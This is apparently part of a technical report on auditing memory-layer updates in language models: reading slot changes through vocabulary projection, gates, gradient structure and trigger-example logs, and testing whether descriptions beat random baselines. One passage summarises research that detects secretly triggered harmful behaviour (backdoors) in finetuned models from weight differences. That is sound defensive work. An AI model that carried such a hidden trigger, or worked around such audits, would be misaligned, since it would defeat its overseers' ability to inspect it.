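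The list may correctly show which words a value vector promotes, but later layers may strengthen or cancel that effect. The vector may also encode something other than output words. For example, a slot that the model reads at the words "Rising Damp" might write a signal that a later attention step picks up several tokens further on, when the question mentions the cat. The slot's list could look like noise even though the model cannot answer without the slot. In 2020, Geva and colleagues called it naive to assume that all layers work in the same space as the output, and they offered the mismatch as a possible reason for the failures in their lower layers.

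How bad this is at layer 12 of 22 is unclear. By relative depth, that layer corresponds to about layer 9 in the 16-layer model, where agreement with the next word was still close to zero. Newer models give a friendlier picture. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, measured how sharply each row's token scores peak, using a statistic called kurtosis:

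Kurt = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

The excess kurtosis of a bell curve is 0. If 10 tokens out of 10,000 score 10 and the others score 0, it is about 995, and if half score 10 and half score 0, it is −2. A high value therefore means that a vector acts strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the others.

In OLMo-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the typical kurtosis started near zero, rose steeply early in training, and ended highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers. Layer 12 of 22 is at a relative depth within that middle band. Kurtosis separates readable value vectors from ordinary ones. Earlier researchers had identified value vectors that each promote a single concept, and in two models the median one had a higher kurtosis than 90% and 95%, respectively, of random value vectors from the same layers. But a sharp token list can be a poor guide to what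 the model predicts next, so these measurements do not overturn the 2020 result. An auditor could at least use kurtosis to sort several hundred changed slots and read the sharpest first.

### Better readings of the same vector

One repair is to translate. For each layer, researchers train a matrix A and a constant vector b so that A h + b, put through the output matrix, comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction, where h is the hidden state at that layer. The technique is known as the tuned lens. A slot contributes only a change to h, and the constant cancels:

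(A (h + v) + b) − (A h + b) = A v

so one projects A v in place of v. This corrects for any steady shift or rotation between a middle layer and the output. It needs text once, to train the translator, and none for each slot. A single matrix can only capture the average effect of the later layers, however, and a slot whose effect depends on the question would remain hard to read. There is also a risk that the translator learns which directions tend to accompany a word, including ones that the model itself does not use to produce it.

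Another repair uses the model itself to interpret the vector. In a framework called Patchscopes, the researcher writes a prompt that repeats words, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello;", and inserts the vector where the next word would go. The model then tends to write out what the vector stands for. Avrahamy and colleagues used this method to check a third repair, for vectors whose word lists mix several themes.

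The method, called ROTATE, starts from one row's weight vector and searches for a nearby vector whose token scores have a much higher kurtosis, penalising any change of angle from the original. It then masks the tokens responsible for the high kurtosis and searches again, for 50 rounds in all, each of which gives a separate token list. The method doesn't require running the model on text.

To test the lists, the researchers removed one direction from a value vector and had the model decode what was left. The share of decoded words that came from that direction's top 50 tokens fell by 87% to 90%. When they removed a different direction instead, the share rose by 14% to 24%. The themes within a row are therefore fairly separate, so a reader can interpret them one at a time. The test doesn't show how removing a direction affects ordinary text, because the prompt encourages the model to treat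 the vector as a word.

Splitting seems to need a careful search. When the team instead repeatedly removed the top tokens from the plain projection and read off the next ones, the result did no better than chance at explaining which texts activate a neuron. That comparison tested the vectors that decide when a neuron is active, which act as keys, so it is weaker evidence about value vectors. Splitting would also produce 25,000 lists for a memory update with 500 slots and 50 lists per slot.

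Some researchers doubt that rows are worth reading directly and instead train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two approaches on eight measures in five models and found similar scores. In one test, simple classifiers had to detect a concept from a few activations in Gemma-2-2B. Their accuracy was 0.846 with the autoencoder, 0.827 with the original rows, and 0.798 with the rows of a transformer whose weights were random. The last score suggests that the test is weak. Some of the other measures involve changing activations and checking the effect on the model, but none tests whether a row's projected tokens describe that effect. The results give an auditor some reason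 to keep reading the original rows, which are what an update to a memory layer changes.

### How often a description fits the effect

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured most directly whether projected tokens describe what a vector does. They studied features, which were either single feed-forward rows or directions from a sparse autoencoder. A language model wrote a short description of each feature from one of three kinds of evidence. The usual kind is a set of texts that activate the feature most. The second is vocabulary projection, with the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. For the third, called TokenChange, they ran the model on 32 short random texts, forced the feature to a high value, and listed the tokens whose scores changed most on average. Unlike projection, TokenChange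 includes what later layers do with the vector.

To test a description, they amplified the feature at four strengths while the model continued three open-ended prompts such as "I think". They produced two more sets of texts by amplifying two random features. A second language model then read the description and all three sets and had to pick the set that matched the description, so random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

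Descriptions based on projection or TokenChange generally beat descriptions based on activating texts on this test, but lost to them on a test of what activates the feature. The margins were often large, up to 15 to 30 points. Combining the kinds of evidence gave the best results overall. In Gemma-2, the combination scored 6 to 10 points above the best single method on both tests.

The scores are discouraging for reading memory slots. The judge chose correctly about 66% of the time for features of the residual stream, but only 45% to 50% of the time for features of the feed-forward layers, which like memory slots contribute one addition among many. Assuming the judge either recognises the right texts or guesses blindly, it recognised about half of the residual-stream features and only about a fifth of the feed-forward ones. Projection also improved with depth. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe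 the test as fairly noisy and suggest that feed-forward features may be harder to steer with, in which case the descriptions could be better than their scores. They also point out that methods based on tokens can only describe what tokens can express, and a feature that tracks a word's position in the sentence has no natural list of tokens.

The projected tokens occasionally also indicate which inputs activate a feature. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 autoencoders were "dead", meaning that no text in a large collection had ever activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the projected tokens and the TokenChange lists, and activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features they tried, often with a single token, but only 9% of the feed-forward ones. An auditor could try the same with a changed slot whose trigger is unknown, though the success rate would probably be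 closer to 9%.

For some features, a reader needs both the promoted tokens and the activating texts to get the full meaning. The team compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had both passed their tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the promoted tokens gave a broader version of the theme in the texts, for another 23 each description supplied a different part of the meaning, and for 13 there was no clear relation. The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* gives an example in which the two descriptions complement each other. The words that most activate one Gemma-2 feature include "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and the tokens it promotes are "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The feature helps the model write phrases such as "election year". A reader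 who saw only the promoted tokens would have thought the feature was about calendars.

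## What can be read from the change in a slot of a gated memory layer?

Vocabulary projection gives a feed-forward row one ranking of tokens, which the input can at most reverse. In a gated memory layer, the gate rescales each dimension of a slot separately, so the slot has no fixed ranking and may promote different tokens on different texts. An auditor therefore has to project the slot and the gate together.

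### From a slot to a token's score

Let γ(x) stand for the gate silu(W₁ x). The layer's output is W₂ (y ⊙ γ(x)), and y is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the output splits into one part per slot. If that part went straight to the model's final scores, slot i would change the score of token w by

pᵢ(x) · e_w · W₂ (vᵢ ⊙ γ(x))

where pᵢ(x) is the slot's read weight (its softmax weight), vᵢ is its value vector and e_w is the token's column in the output matrix. This is the slot's direct contribution. It leaves out the final normalisation and anything that later layers do.

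The formula is derived from the published equations, and nobody seems to have tested it on a trained model. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) introduced the procedure in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* and counted how many of the trainable slots the model read at each word of a text. They did not project those slots onto the vocabulary, and no later study appears to have done so.

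The same algebra suggests another way to read a slot. The layer's output is the sum of the 1,024 columns of W₂, each multiplied by the matching entry of y ⊙ γ(x). Each column has a fixed token list, so a slot can be read as 1,024 column weights, which the gate scales for the current input. Sparse memory finetuning never changes W₂, so an auditor could label the columns once and describe every changed slot by the columns whose weights changed most. It is unclear whether the labels would make sense, because a million slots share each column and it may mix many themes.

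A gate entry can also be slightly negative, because the silu function dips to about −0.28, and it then weakly reverses its dimension.

### One slot, two token lists

In the earlier toy vocabulary, "Vienna" has the column (1, 0), "Paris" has (0, 1), and "cat" and "the" have the opposite columns. Suppose W₂ leaves vectors unchanged, an update changes a slot's value vector by (2, 2), and two later texts both retrieve the slot with a read weight of 1.

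| Gate | Value change after the gate | Vienna | Paris | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| First text: (1, 0.2) | (2, 0.4) | 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Second text: (0.2, 1) | (0.4, 2) | 0.4 | 2 | −2 | −0.4 |

The slot promotes "Vienna" on the first text and "Paris" on the second. A reader who ignored the gate would find the two tied at the top. That is a fair list of what the slot can promote, but it doesn't show when the slot promotes each word.

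How much this matters depends on how much real gates vary, and no one has published measurements of that for the models used in sparse memory finetuning. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) gives a hint from a related design, a memory layer that rewrites its own slots while it reads a text and whose gate is a single number per token. On a Wikipedia article about a company, the gate in a lower layer stayed high on almost every token, while the gate in a higher layer spiked at rare names such as "Llion Jones". So trained gates can depend strongly on the input.

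A gate that is a single number cannot reorder a slot's tokens. Other versions of the memory layer also avoid this problem, at least as their formulas are written. Goyal and colleagues' formula has one overall scale instead of a gate with an entry for each dimension, and the simplest layer that Berges and colleagues tried has no gate. Berges and colleagues kept the gate because it gave better results, though in their comparison of variants the overall training loss was 2.11 with or without it.

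### Which gate to use

The easiest choice is the average gate over a large sample of ordinary text. Because the direct contribution is linear in the gate, projecting a slot with the average gate gives the average of its projections on all those tokens, which may not describe any of them. In the toy model, the two gates average to (0.6, 0.6), which brings back the tie between "Vienna" and "Paris". Most tokens in the sample also never retrieve the slot, so their gates are irrelevant to what it does.

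A better choice is to weight each token's gate by how strongly that token reads the slot:

Γᵢ = Σₓ pᵢ(x) γ(x)

Projecting vᵢ ⊙ Γᵢ gives the sum of the slot's direct contributions over the whole sample. Only texts that retrieve the slot add to this sum, and its trigger examples add the most. The sum can still mix unrelated contexts, especially since a slot in a four-head layer has four keys. An auditor could group the trigger examples by similar gates and project the slot once per group, which would produce two separate lists for the toy slot.

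Trigger examples may be scarce for the slots that matter most, because the selection rule favours slots that the layer rarely reads on background text. An auditor with a guess about the new fact can get around this by writing a question, running the model on it, and taking the gate at the token just before the expected answer. The formula then gives the direct contribution of every changed slot for that question, without averaging, up to the final normalisation.

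If a model has a single memory layer, the auditor can take the gates from either version of the model, because the update doesn't change the layer's input. This doesn't hold for the retrofitted model of Gupta and colleagues, which has memory at three depths. In the larger models of Berges and colleagues, three layers share one table, so the same slot could need a different set of token lists at each depth.

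### Why to read the change and not the whole value

Once an update has added the value change Δvᵢ to a slot, the slot's direct contribution has two terms:

pᵢ(x) · e_w · W₂ (vᵢ ⊙ γ(x)) + pᵢ(x) · e_w · W₂ (Δvᵢ ⊙ γ(x))

The old model already had the first term, so only the second is new. Summed over all changed slots, the update alters the layer's output on input x by

W₂ ((Σᵢ pᵢ(x) Δvᵢ) ⊙ γ(x))

With one memory layer, the update can affect the model's behaviour on a text only through this vector, which is computed at each token.

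The whole value vector mixes the update's change with whatever pretraining left in the slot. Suppose the toy slot started at (0, 5) and the update added (2, 0). The new value is (2, 5), which with a fully open gate scores "Paris" at 5 and "Vienna" at 2. Someone reading the whole vector would conclude that the slot is about Paris, though the update only raised "Vienna". The procedure chooses slots that the layer rarely reads on ordinary text, but those slots may not be empty.

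Work on other kinds of model supports reading the change in weights. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) examined CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, before and after further training on particular topics. The main directions in its attention weights barely moved, but the main directions of the difference between old and new weights mostly matched the new topic, as judged by a language model. After training on flower photographs, the concepts that matched these directions included "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower".

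Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, looked for directions in language-model weights that reveal hidden behaviours. When they applied their method without subtracting the base model's weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. An auditor who has only the updated model cannot do this subtraction either, and so cannot compute the value change.

### What one training step writes into a slot

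Recall that one step of plain gradient descent changes a chosen slot by

Δvᵢ = −η Σᵤ pᵢ(u) g(u)

The gradient g(u) at token position u is the same for every slot. For each trained position u, the step therefore adds the same direction, −g(u), to every chosen slot that the layer read there, in proportion to the slot's read weight.

If the later layers are ignored, one can also write down what the direction contains. Let n be the token that actually comes next at position u, and let P(w) be the probability that the model gave each token w. The training error is −log P(n), and following it back through W₂ and the gate gives, apart from the final normalisation,

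−g(u) ≈ γ(u) ⊙ W₂ᵀ (e_n − Σ_w P(w) e_w)

The slot moves towards the column of the correct next word and away from the columns of the words the model had expected. The model's previous guess may therefore appear at the bottom of a changed slot's token list.

The gate acts both when training writes to the slot and when a later text reads it. Suppose training reads the toy slot at two positions. The gate is (1, 0.2) at the first, where the next word is "Vienna", and (0.2, 1) at the second, where the next word is "Paris". If we leave out the term for the expected words and set η times the read weight to 2, the step adds (2, 0) for "Vienna" and (0, 2) for "Paris". The total is (2, 2), the change in the table above. One slot can therefore hold two facts that the gate separates, and each fact is easiest to see under the gate that was active when the model learned it. This is a reason to read the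 change using the gates from the slot's trigger examples, provided those examples resemble the training text.

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, derived the equivalent result for ordinary feed-forward layers and tested it. For each of 100 false facts, such as that Lionel Messi plays for "Paris", they computed the gradient that would teach it to GPT-2 or Llama-2-7B in a single step. When they edited GPT-2 to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the gradient vectors in most layers projected to "Paris" or related words such as "Macron", though some in the lower layers were hard to explain. They could also teach a fact without computing a gradient, by adding the answer's output column to one layer's value vectors, scaled by how active each row was. This method matched leading editing methods on the edited prompt but carried over to paraphrases less well than one of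 them.

Katz and colleagues' results are more encouraging for reading memory slots than those of Dar and colleagues, who found the changes in value vectors unreadable after training a classifier. This is because Katz and colleagues taught the model to produce a particular word, as sparse memory finetuning does.

### Many slots, few directions

If every chosen slot receives a mixture of the same directions, several hundred changed slots may contain far fewer than several hundred separate things to read. Stack the value changes of t slots into a table ΔV with one row per slot. The update rule then becomes a product of two matrices:

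ΔV = −η P G

P holds the read weights, with one row per slot and one column per token position. G holds the gradients, with one row per position. The rank of ΔV, which is its number of independent directions, cannot exceed the number of token positions.

Singular value decomposition is the standard way to find such shared directions. It rewrites a matrix as a sum of patterns in order of size. Here each pattern would consist of one direction and a number for each slot, which gives how much of that direction the slot received. Take three slots and two token positions, and let the first position write (4, 0) and the second (0, 1):

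| Slot | Read weight at first position | Read weight at second position | Value change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) |

The decomposition's first direction is about (1, 0.09) and accounts for 97% of the total squared change. An auditor could read that one direction, which means "Vienna" in the toy vocabulary, instead of the three slots. The auditor would still need a gate, and the natural one comes from the trigger examples of the slots that received most of the direction.

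Katz and colleagues found evidence that a few directions dominate. The rank of their gradients almost always equalled the number of tokens in the prompt, as the algebra predicts, but most positions contributed vectors of nearly zero length. When they projected individual rows of the gradient, the resulting tokens all traced back to only one or two of the vectors. If memory updates behave the same way, an auditor might need to read only a handful of lists per fact, instead of 500 lists, which would take about 71 hours.

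Zhong and Raghunathan show that such directions can be useful after much longer training. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, they decomposed the difference between a finetuned model's weights and its base model's, and kept the 20 strongest directions. They then flagged any text whose hidden states were unusually far along one of these directions. In eight of nine set-ups, this caught at least 93% of the responses to prompts containing a secret trigger for harmful behaviour, with fewer than 1% false alarms. In the ninth it caught 67%, and they attribute the lower rate to trigger words that were common in ordinary chats.

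To interpret a direction, they collected the chats that scored highest and lowest along it, out of a million, and had a language model summarise them. Dar and colleagues saw no pattern when they projected the changes in the same kinds of matrices, so such changes may contain information that token lists don't show. But reading the changes through chats can't reveal a behaviour that never occurs in the sample.

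The method also missed some content that the models had seen in training. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the finetuning data for OLMo, an open model, yet none of the directions' summaries mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this content may not have changed the model's behaviour much.

### Where the relation weakens

The limit on rank barely constrains real updates. Lin and colleagues fill each batch with 64 paraphrases of up to 64 tokens. At about 20 tokens each, a batch has nearly 1,300 positions, more than the 500 rows of ΔV, so all 500 changes could point in independent directions. When they taught the model from documents, each batch had up to 32,768 positions and they updated 10,000 slots.

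Whether a few directions still dominate depends on how similar the gradients are. All 64 paraphrases contain "Vienna", and if the model gives the name a low probability each time, the gradients at those positions should point in similar directions. But the model also learns to predict all the other words, such as "feline" for the cat in one paraphrase and "beloved" in another, and this changes the slots too. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues computed the error only on the answer.

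Repeated training steps make the change in a slot harder to read, because a slot updated for several facts contains the sum of their changes. Singular value decomposition may return blends of two related facts, since it returns directions at right angles to one another and the facts' own directions need not be. Long training can also spread the change over many directions. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) decomposed the weight difference between two versions of a 64-layer model that had gone through reinforcement learning on code, and the ten strongest directions in each matrix explained only 10% to 19% of the variance.

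The change in a slot also depends on the optimizer. Adam and AdamW divide each number's step by a running estimate of its typical gradient size. On the first step this cancels the gradient's size, so every number with a non-zero gradient moves by about the same amount. If a slot's gradient is (0.9, 0.01), plain gradient descent moves the first number 90 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both equally. The change then points in a different direction, which can have a different token list, and its length no longer reflects how strongly the layer read the slot. Lin and colleagues settled on plain gradient descent for sparse memory finetuning, so the relation should hold for each step in their experiments.

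The change in a slot would be hard to trace to a single question in the model of Gupta and colleagues. They trained it with AdamW for three passes over 60,000 exam questions in batches of 16. That is 11,250 steps, each changing up to 512 of the 16,384 slots in a layer. If the updates were spread evenly, each slot would change about 350 times, so subtracting the old table from the new one would give a sum of hundreds of small changes for almost every slot.

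The last difficulty is that the true gradient g(u) passes back through all the layers above the memory layer, so training adjusts a slot for its indirect effects as well as its direct ones. Katz and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2 XL, where the largest updates in the early layers came from the tokens that named the subject of the fact, and the largest in the second quarter of the layers came from the last token of the prompt. Projection misses the indirect effects. To include them, an auditor has to run both versions of the model on a text and compare their predictions, which requires knowing what text to try.

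## Which inputs retrieve a slot, and can a reader name what they share?

In a model with a single memory layer, the old and new versions can differ on a text only if the text retrieves at least one changed slot. To find where the versions might differ, an auditor therefore has to find out which texts retrieve the changed slots, and that depends on the keys. Keys are harder to read than value vectors, so researchers usually collect the texts that match a key best and look for something those texts have in common.

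### Why a key is hard to read directly

A value vector at least ends up in the residual stream, where the model's output matrix can turn it into a list of tokens. A key never leaves the memory layer. The layer only compares it with queries, so its numbers mean nothing apart from the matrix W_q that produces the queries. A reader can translate the key back, because

q · kᵢ = (W_q x) · kᵢ = x · (W_qᵀ kᵢ)

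The vector W_qᵀ kᵢ is the direction in the incoming vector x that raises the slot's score, and a reader could project it onto the vocabulary to get a list of tokens. Dar and colleagues found sentiment words in feed-forward keys with a similar method. But in a middle layer, x mixes the current word with its context and a partial prediction of the next word, and a token list captures only some of that. Lample and colleagues also allow a query network with several layers, in which case no single matrix maps the key to a direction in x.

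Even a perfect translation of a slot's key would not be enough to predict which inputs retrieve the slot. Each head reads the 32 highest-scoring slots, however well or badly they match the input, so whether a slot is read depends on the other slots' scores as well as its own.

Product keys add another difficulty. In a table of a million slots, 1,024 slots share each half-key, so whatever a reader learns from one half applies equally to 1,023 other slots, most of which the update never touched. Only the pairing is specific to the slot. The layer can read a slot only at a token where both of its half-keys rank among the best 32 in their lists of 1,024. Suppose one half-key ranked that high on mentions of animals and the other on British television. Their slot would be available only where a text brings the two together, as a sentence about the cat in *Rising Damp* does. That would make slots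 easy to read, but no one seems to have shown that half-keys have themes of this kind, and each one has to work in 1,024 different pairings. (Some designs avoid the problem by making lookups depend on the token alone, as in *MemoryLLM* (2026).)

### From a log of reads to a description

An auditor can instead run a large corpus through the model and log every read. At each token, the log records which slots the layer read, through which head, with what weight, and the text up to that point. The model in the sparse memory finetuning experiments makes 128 reads per token, so ten million tokens produce 1.28 billion records, but an auditor studying 500 changed slots can discard reads of all other slots. Goyal and colleagues' training code already attaches a hook to each memory layer to count how often the layer reads each slot in a batch. An auditor's version would also have to save the weight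 and position of each read.

The next step is to sort each slot's records by score or by softmax weight and keep the top ones as its trigger examples. Sorting by score shows what the key responds to, while sorting by weight shows where the slot has an effect. The two orders can differ because a slot's weight also depends on the other slots' scores. If the two best slots for a query score 5 and 1, the softmax gives them weights of 0.98 and 0.02, but if both score 9, each gets 0.5. The auditor should also keep a separate list for each of the four heads. Lample and colleagues saw very little overlap between the slots that two heads select for the same input, so a mixed list may combine unrelated texts.

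A person or a language model then reads the examples and writes a short description, which needs testing on texts that were not used to write it. Suppose the description is "pets in television programmes" and 40 of 100 new passages fit it. If the layer retrieves the slot on 30 of those 40 and on 30 of the other 60, the description has a precision of 0.75 (30 of the 40 passages that fit it) and a recall of 0.5 (30 of the 60 passages that retrieve the slot). The trigger examples alone could not have revealed that the description misses half of the passages that retrieve the slot.

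The last step is to switch the slot off. Sharkey and colleagues point out that strongly activating examples give only a correlational explanation. They show what tends to be present when a component is active, but not what causes the activation, and even less about how the activation affects the model's output. Removing the slot from the search lets the 33rd-best slot in and changes all the retrieved slots' weights. Setting its value vector to zero preserves the other slots' contributions, but also deletes whatever pretraining had stored there. For an audit, the best choice is to restore the old value vector, which removes only what the update added to the slot and leaves the rest of the layer alone. If the description is right and the slot matters, the model's predictions should change on passages that fit the description and hardly anywhere else.

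A good description can fail this test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined descriptions that GPT-4 had written for individual neurons (single rows of a feed-forward layer). In most tasks, intervening on the neurons that the descriptions picked out had about the same effect as intervening on random neurons. The only exception was neurons for numerical expressions, where a simple baseline that chose neurons by how well their activity tracked the pattern still did far better. Changing a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour in any task, so an auditor who restores one slot and sees no change has learned little, and should restore all the slots with the same description together.

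### One log for both versions of the model

When a model has one memory layer, sparse memory finetuning leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so the layer reads the same slots with the same weights on any given text. A log of these reads made before the update remains accurate after it.

The same argument holds after any number of updates, as long as each changes only value vectors. An auditor could run the corpus through the model once, store the log, and look up the changed rows after every update. Lin and colleagues use the same property for a different purpose. They count background reads once, before finetuning, and suggest storing the counts with the model, because the counts stay correct as the model learns. Full finetuning would make both the log and the counts unreliable, since it also changes the layers that produce the queries.

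The guarantee covers only texts given to both versions. When each version writes its own answer, the new one may produce "Vienna" where the old one produced something else, and from the next token on they process different texts.

A log of which inputs retrieve a slot also becomes inexact after an update when there are several memory layers. Goyal and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers at depths 8, 12 and 16 of Qwen-2.5-0.5B with memory layers. An update to value vectors at layer 8 changes the vector that reaches layer 12 from x to x + δ, which shifts every slot's score there by kᵢ · W_q δ. Suppose the 32nd-best slot at layer 12 had a score of 1.30 and the 33rd had 1.28. If the first score shifts by −0.01 and the second by +0.02, the two slots swap places and the layer reads a slot it did not read before. Even when the same slots are selected, their weights change, so only the log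 for layer 8 remains exact.

The old log is still useful in such a model. If it shows that a text retrieves no changed slot at layer 8, then the model computes the same thing as before up to layer 12, and the text's reads there are the same. If the text retrieves no changed slot at layer 12 either, its reads at layer 16 are also the same. The log is unreliable only from the first read of a changed slot onwards, but the texts with such reads are the ones an auditor cares about, and the auditor has to run those through the new model.

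The drift also affects training. Goyal and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues, compute their background counts once, before sparse finetuning begins. In Goyal and colleagues' model, the counts for layers 12 and 16 slowly go out of date, so the procedure may protect slots that ordinary text no longer uses much and overwrite slots that it now uses more. The problem is worse in the larger models of Berges and colleagues, because three layers share one table. If the training text retrieves a slot only at the highest of the three layers, updating that slot also changes it for the lowest layer, where quite different texts may retrieve it.

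### What people have seen in trigger examples

Geva and colleagues first tried this kind of reading at scale in 2020, on feed-forward layers. They sampled 160 keys, ten from each layer of a 16-layer model. For every sentence in the model's training set, they computed each key's coefficient on every prefix, so "I love dogs" counted as three inputs ("I", "I love" and "I love dogs"). They kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients for each key. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25.

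The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 per key on average, and between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. For example, one key in the first layer matched texts ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 6 matched military texts ending in "base" or "bases". A key in layer 13 matched texts ending partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 matched texts about television shows. Most patterns in layers 1 to 9 were shallow, often just a shared last word, while layers 10 to 16 had more patterns based on topic or meaning.

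To check the difference between layers, Geva and colleagues took 1,600 keys with 50 trigger examples each, removed one token from each example, and measured how the coefficient changed. Removing the last token changed it more than removing the first, but less so in the upper layers. This is stronger evidence than the students' labels, because the experiment changes the inputs instead of only sorting them.

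These results were encouraging, but the labelling was lenient. A pattern counted even if only three of a key's 25 prefixes shared it, one person labelled each key, and there was no comparison set of random prefixes. Keys also had 3.6 patterns on average, so a typical key has no single description, even in a small model trained on Wikipedia.

Ye and colleagues ran a stricter test on Gemma-2-2B in 2025. One of them labeled 50 layer-13 features from each of four sources, without knowing which source a feature came from. The annotator read the ten texts that activated each feature most strongly, out of 200 million tokens of web text. A feature was labeled superficial if it followed a particular word or type of punctuation, conceptual if it followed an idea spread over several tokens, and uninterpretable if it had no clear pattern.

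| Source of the 50 features | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward rows | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Feed-forward rows, keeping only the ten most active per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

A transcoder is a separate sparse network trained to imitate the feed-forward layer. The annotator found no pattern in 72% of the feed-forward rows, whereas the students in Geva and colleagues' study found one in every key. The two studies used different models and texts, but their different criteria probably explain much of the gap. Three mentions of ships in a key's 25 examples would count as a pattern for Geva and colleagues, while a row fails the annotator's test if only two or three of its ten examples seem related. The stricter criterion is the relevant one for an auditor, since a description that covers three examples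 in 25 would be wrong about most of the texts that retrieve the slot.

### How much a good description score proves

Ye and colleagues also scored descriptions automatically, which allows a comparison with a model that has learned nothing. GPT-4o read examples of a feature's activity and summarised them in a phrase. It then received 14 new texts, two of which activated the feature, and labelled each text using only the summary. The score is the share of correct labels, averaged over features.

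| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward rows | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Feed-forward rows, keeping only the ten most active per token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Feed-forward rows of a randomly initialised model | 0.679 | 0.656 |

The absolute scores are hard to interpret because, as Ye and colleagues describe the test, a judge that labelled every text inactive would get 12 of the 14 right, and its score of 0.857 would be higher than any in the table. The comparison with the random model is more informative. In Gemma-2-2B, the trained model's rows scored only 0.031 higher than the random model's, less than half a text in 14. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was about 1.3 texts. Both gaps are far smaller than the reported error margins of around ±0.25.

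In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control that gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, the scores fell to about chance. This suggests that a random network can have describable features because a word normally gets the same vector each time it occurs.

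The control suggests where the scores come from. A random network still gives the word "bank" roughly the same vector each time, so some random direction will respond to "bank" more than to anything else, and a describer who writes "the word bank" will be right. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the tokens on which a feature is active,

H = −Σ_w a(w) log₂ a(w)

where a(w) is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token w. If all the activity falls on one word, H is 0, and if it is spread evenly over eight words, H is 3 bits. In the trained models entropy rose with depth, so the features in later layers depended less on single words. In the random ones it stayed low. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers always include a random baseline and measure how abstract the features are as well as how describable.

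In a related test, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed either the directions or the activation patterns of an autoencoder's features at their random starting values, or let the directions move only a little. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

A high description score is weak evidence that training stored anything meaningful in a row. The description may still be true, because even a random row can respond to "bank". This problem is less serious for an audit than for most interpretability research, because an auditor who has subtracted the two tables already knows that training wrote something into the slot. The auditor needs the description to predict correctly when the layer will read the slot. Single-word descriptions are the easiest to get right but often the least useful.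 An auditor who knows that the layer reads a changed slot at the word "named" has learned little about cats or sitcoms. The auditor also needs a baseline, which is the same table with its half-keys replaced by random vectors of similar length, run on the same corpus. If descriptions of the real slots do no better than this baseline, their patterns come from the text.

There is some reason to expect memory slots to do better than ordinary feed-forward rows. In Ye and colleagues' table, keeping only the ten most active rows per token raised the score nearly to the autoencoder's. But in Gemma-2-2B those ten rows reproduce only 16% of the variance of the feed-forward layer's output, whereas the slots a memory layer reads produce its whole output.

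In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested a model trained with this kind of sparsity from the start. It has five layers of 8,192 rows each, and only the eight most active rows in a layer contribute at any token. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random rows, then labelled 20 new texts for each, half of which activated the row, so guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866. An ordinary model with equally good predictions scored 0.605, and one with the same number of rows scored 0.667. All 20 rows they inspected by hand had a clear theme, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. In the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", removing 11 rows cut the probability of "eat" to about a fifth.

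This is the best evidence that sparse reading makes rows easier to name, but it comes from a small model trained on children's stories, which cover a narrow range of topics. The comparison also lacked an untrained sparse model, which Heap and colleagues' results suggest it needed. None of these experiments used a product-key memory with a million slots. The closest evidence for that case comes from Lin and colleagues, who worked from texts to slots instead. They marked where in a sentence the model read the slots that training would change, and found that these reads often fell at the boundaries of names such as "Michelle Smith-de Bruin". This suggests that many changed slots respond to particular entities, which would help an auditor, but the observation comes from only a few sample sentences.

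### Patterns that depend on the corpus

Trigger examples can only come from the texts someone chose to run. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading this can be. BERT is a language model that produces a vector of 768 numbers for each sentence, and they treated each position in the vector as a neuron. In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were historical statements beginning with a date, and in novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have been confident in a wrong description.

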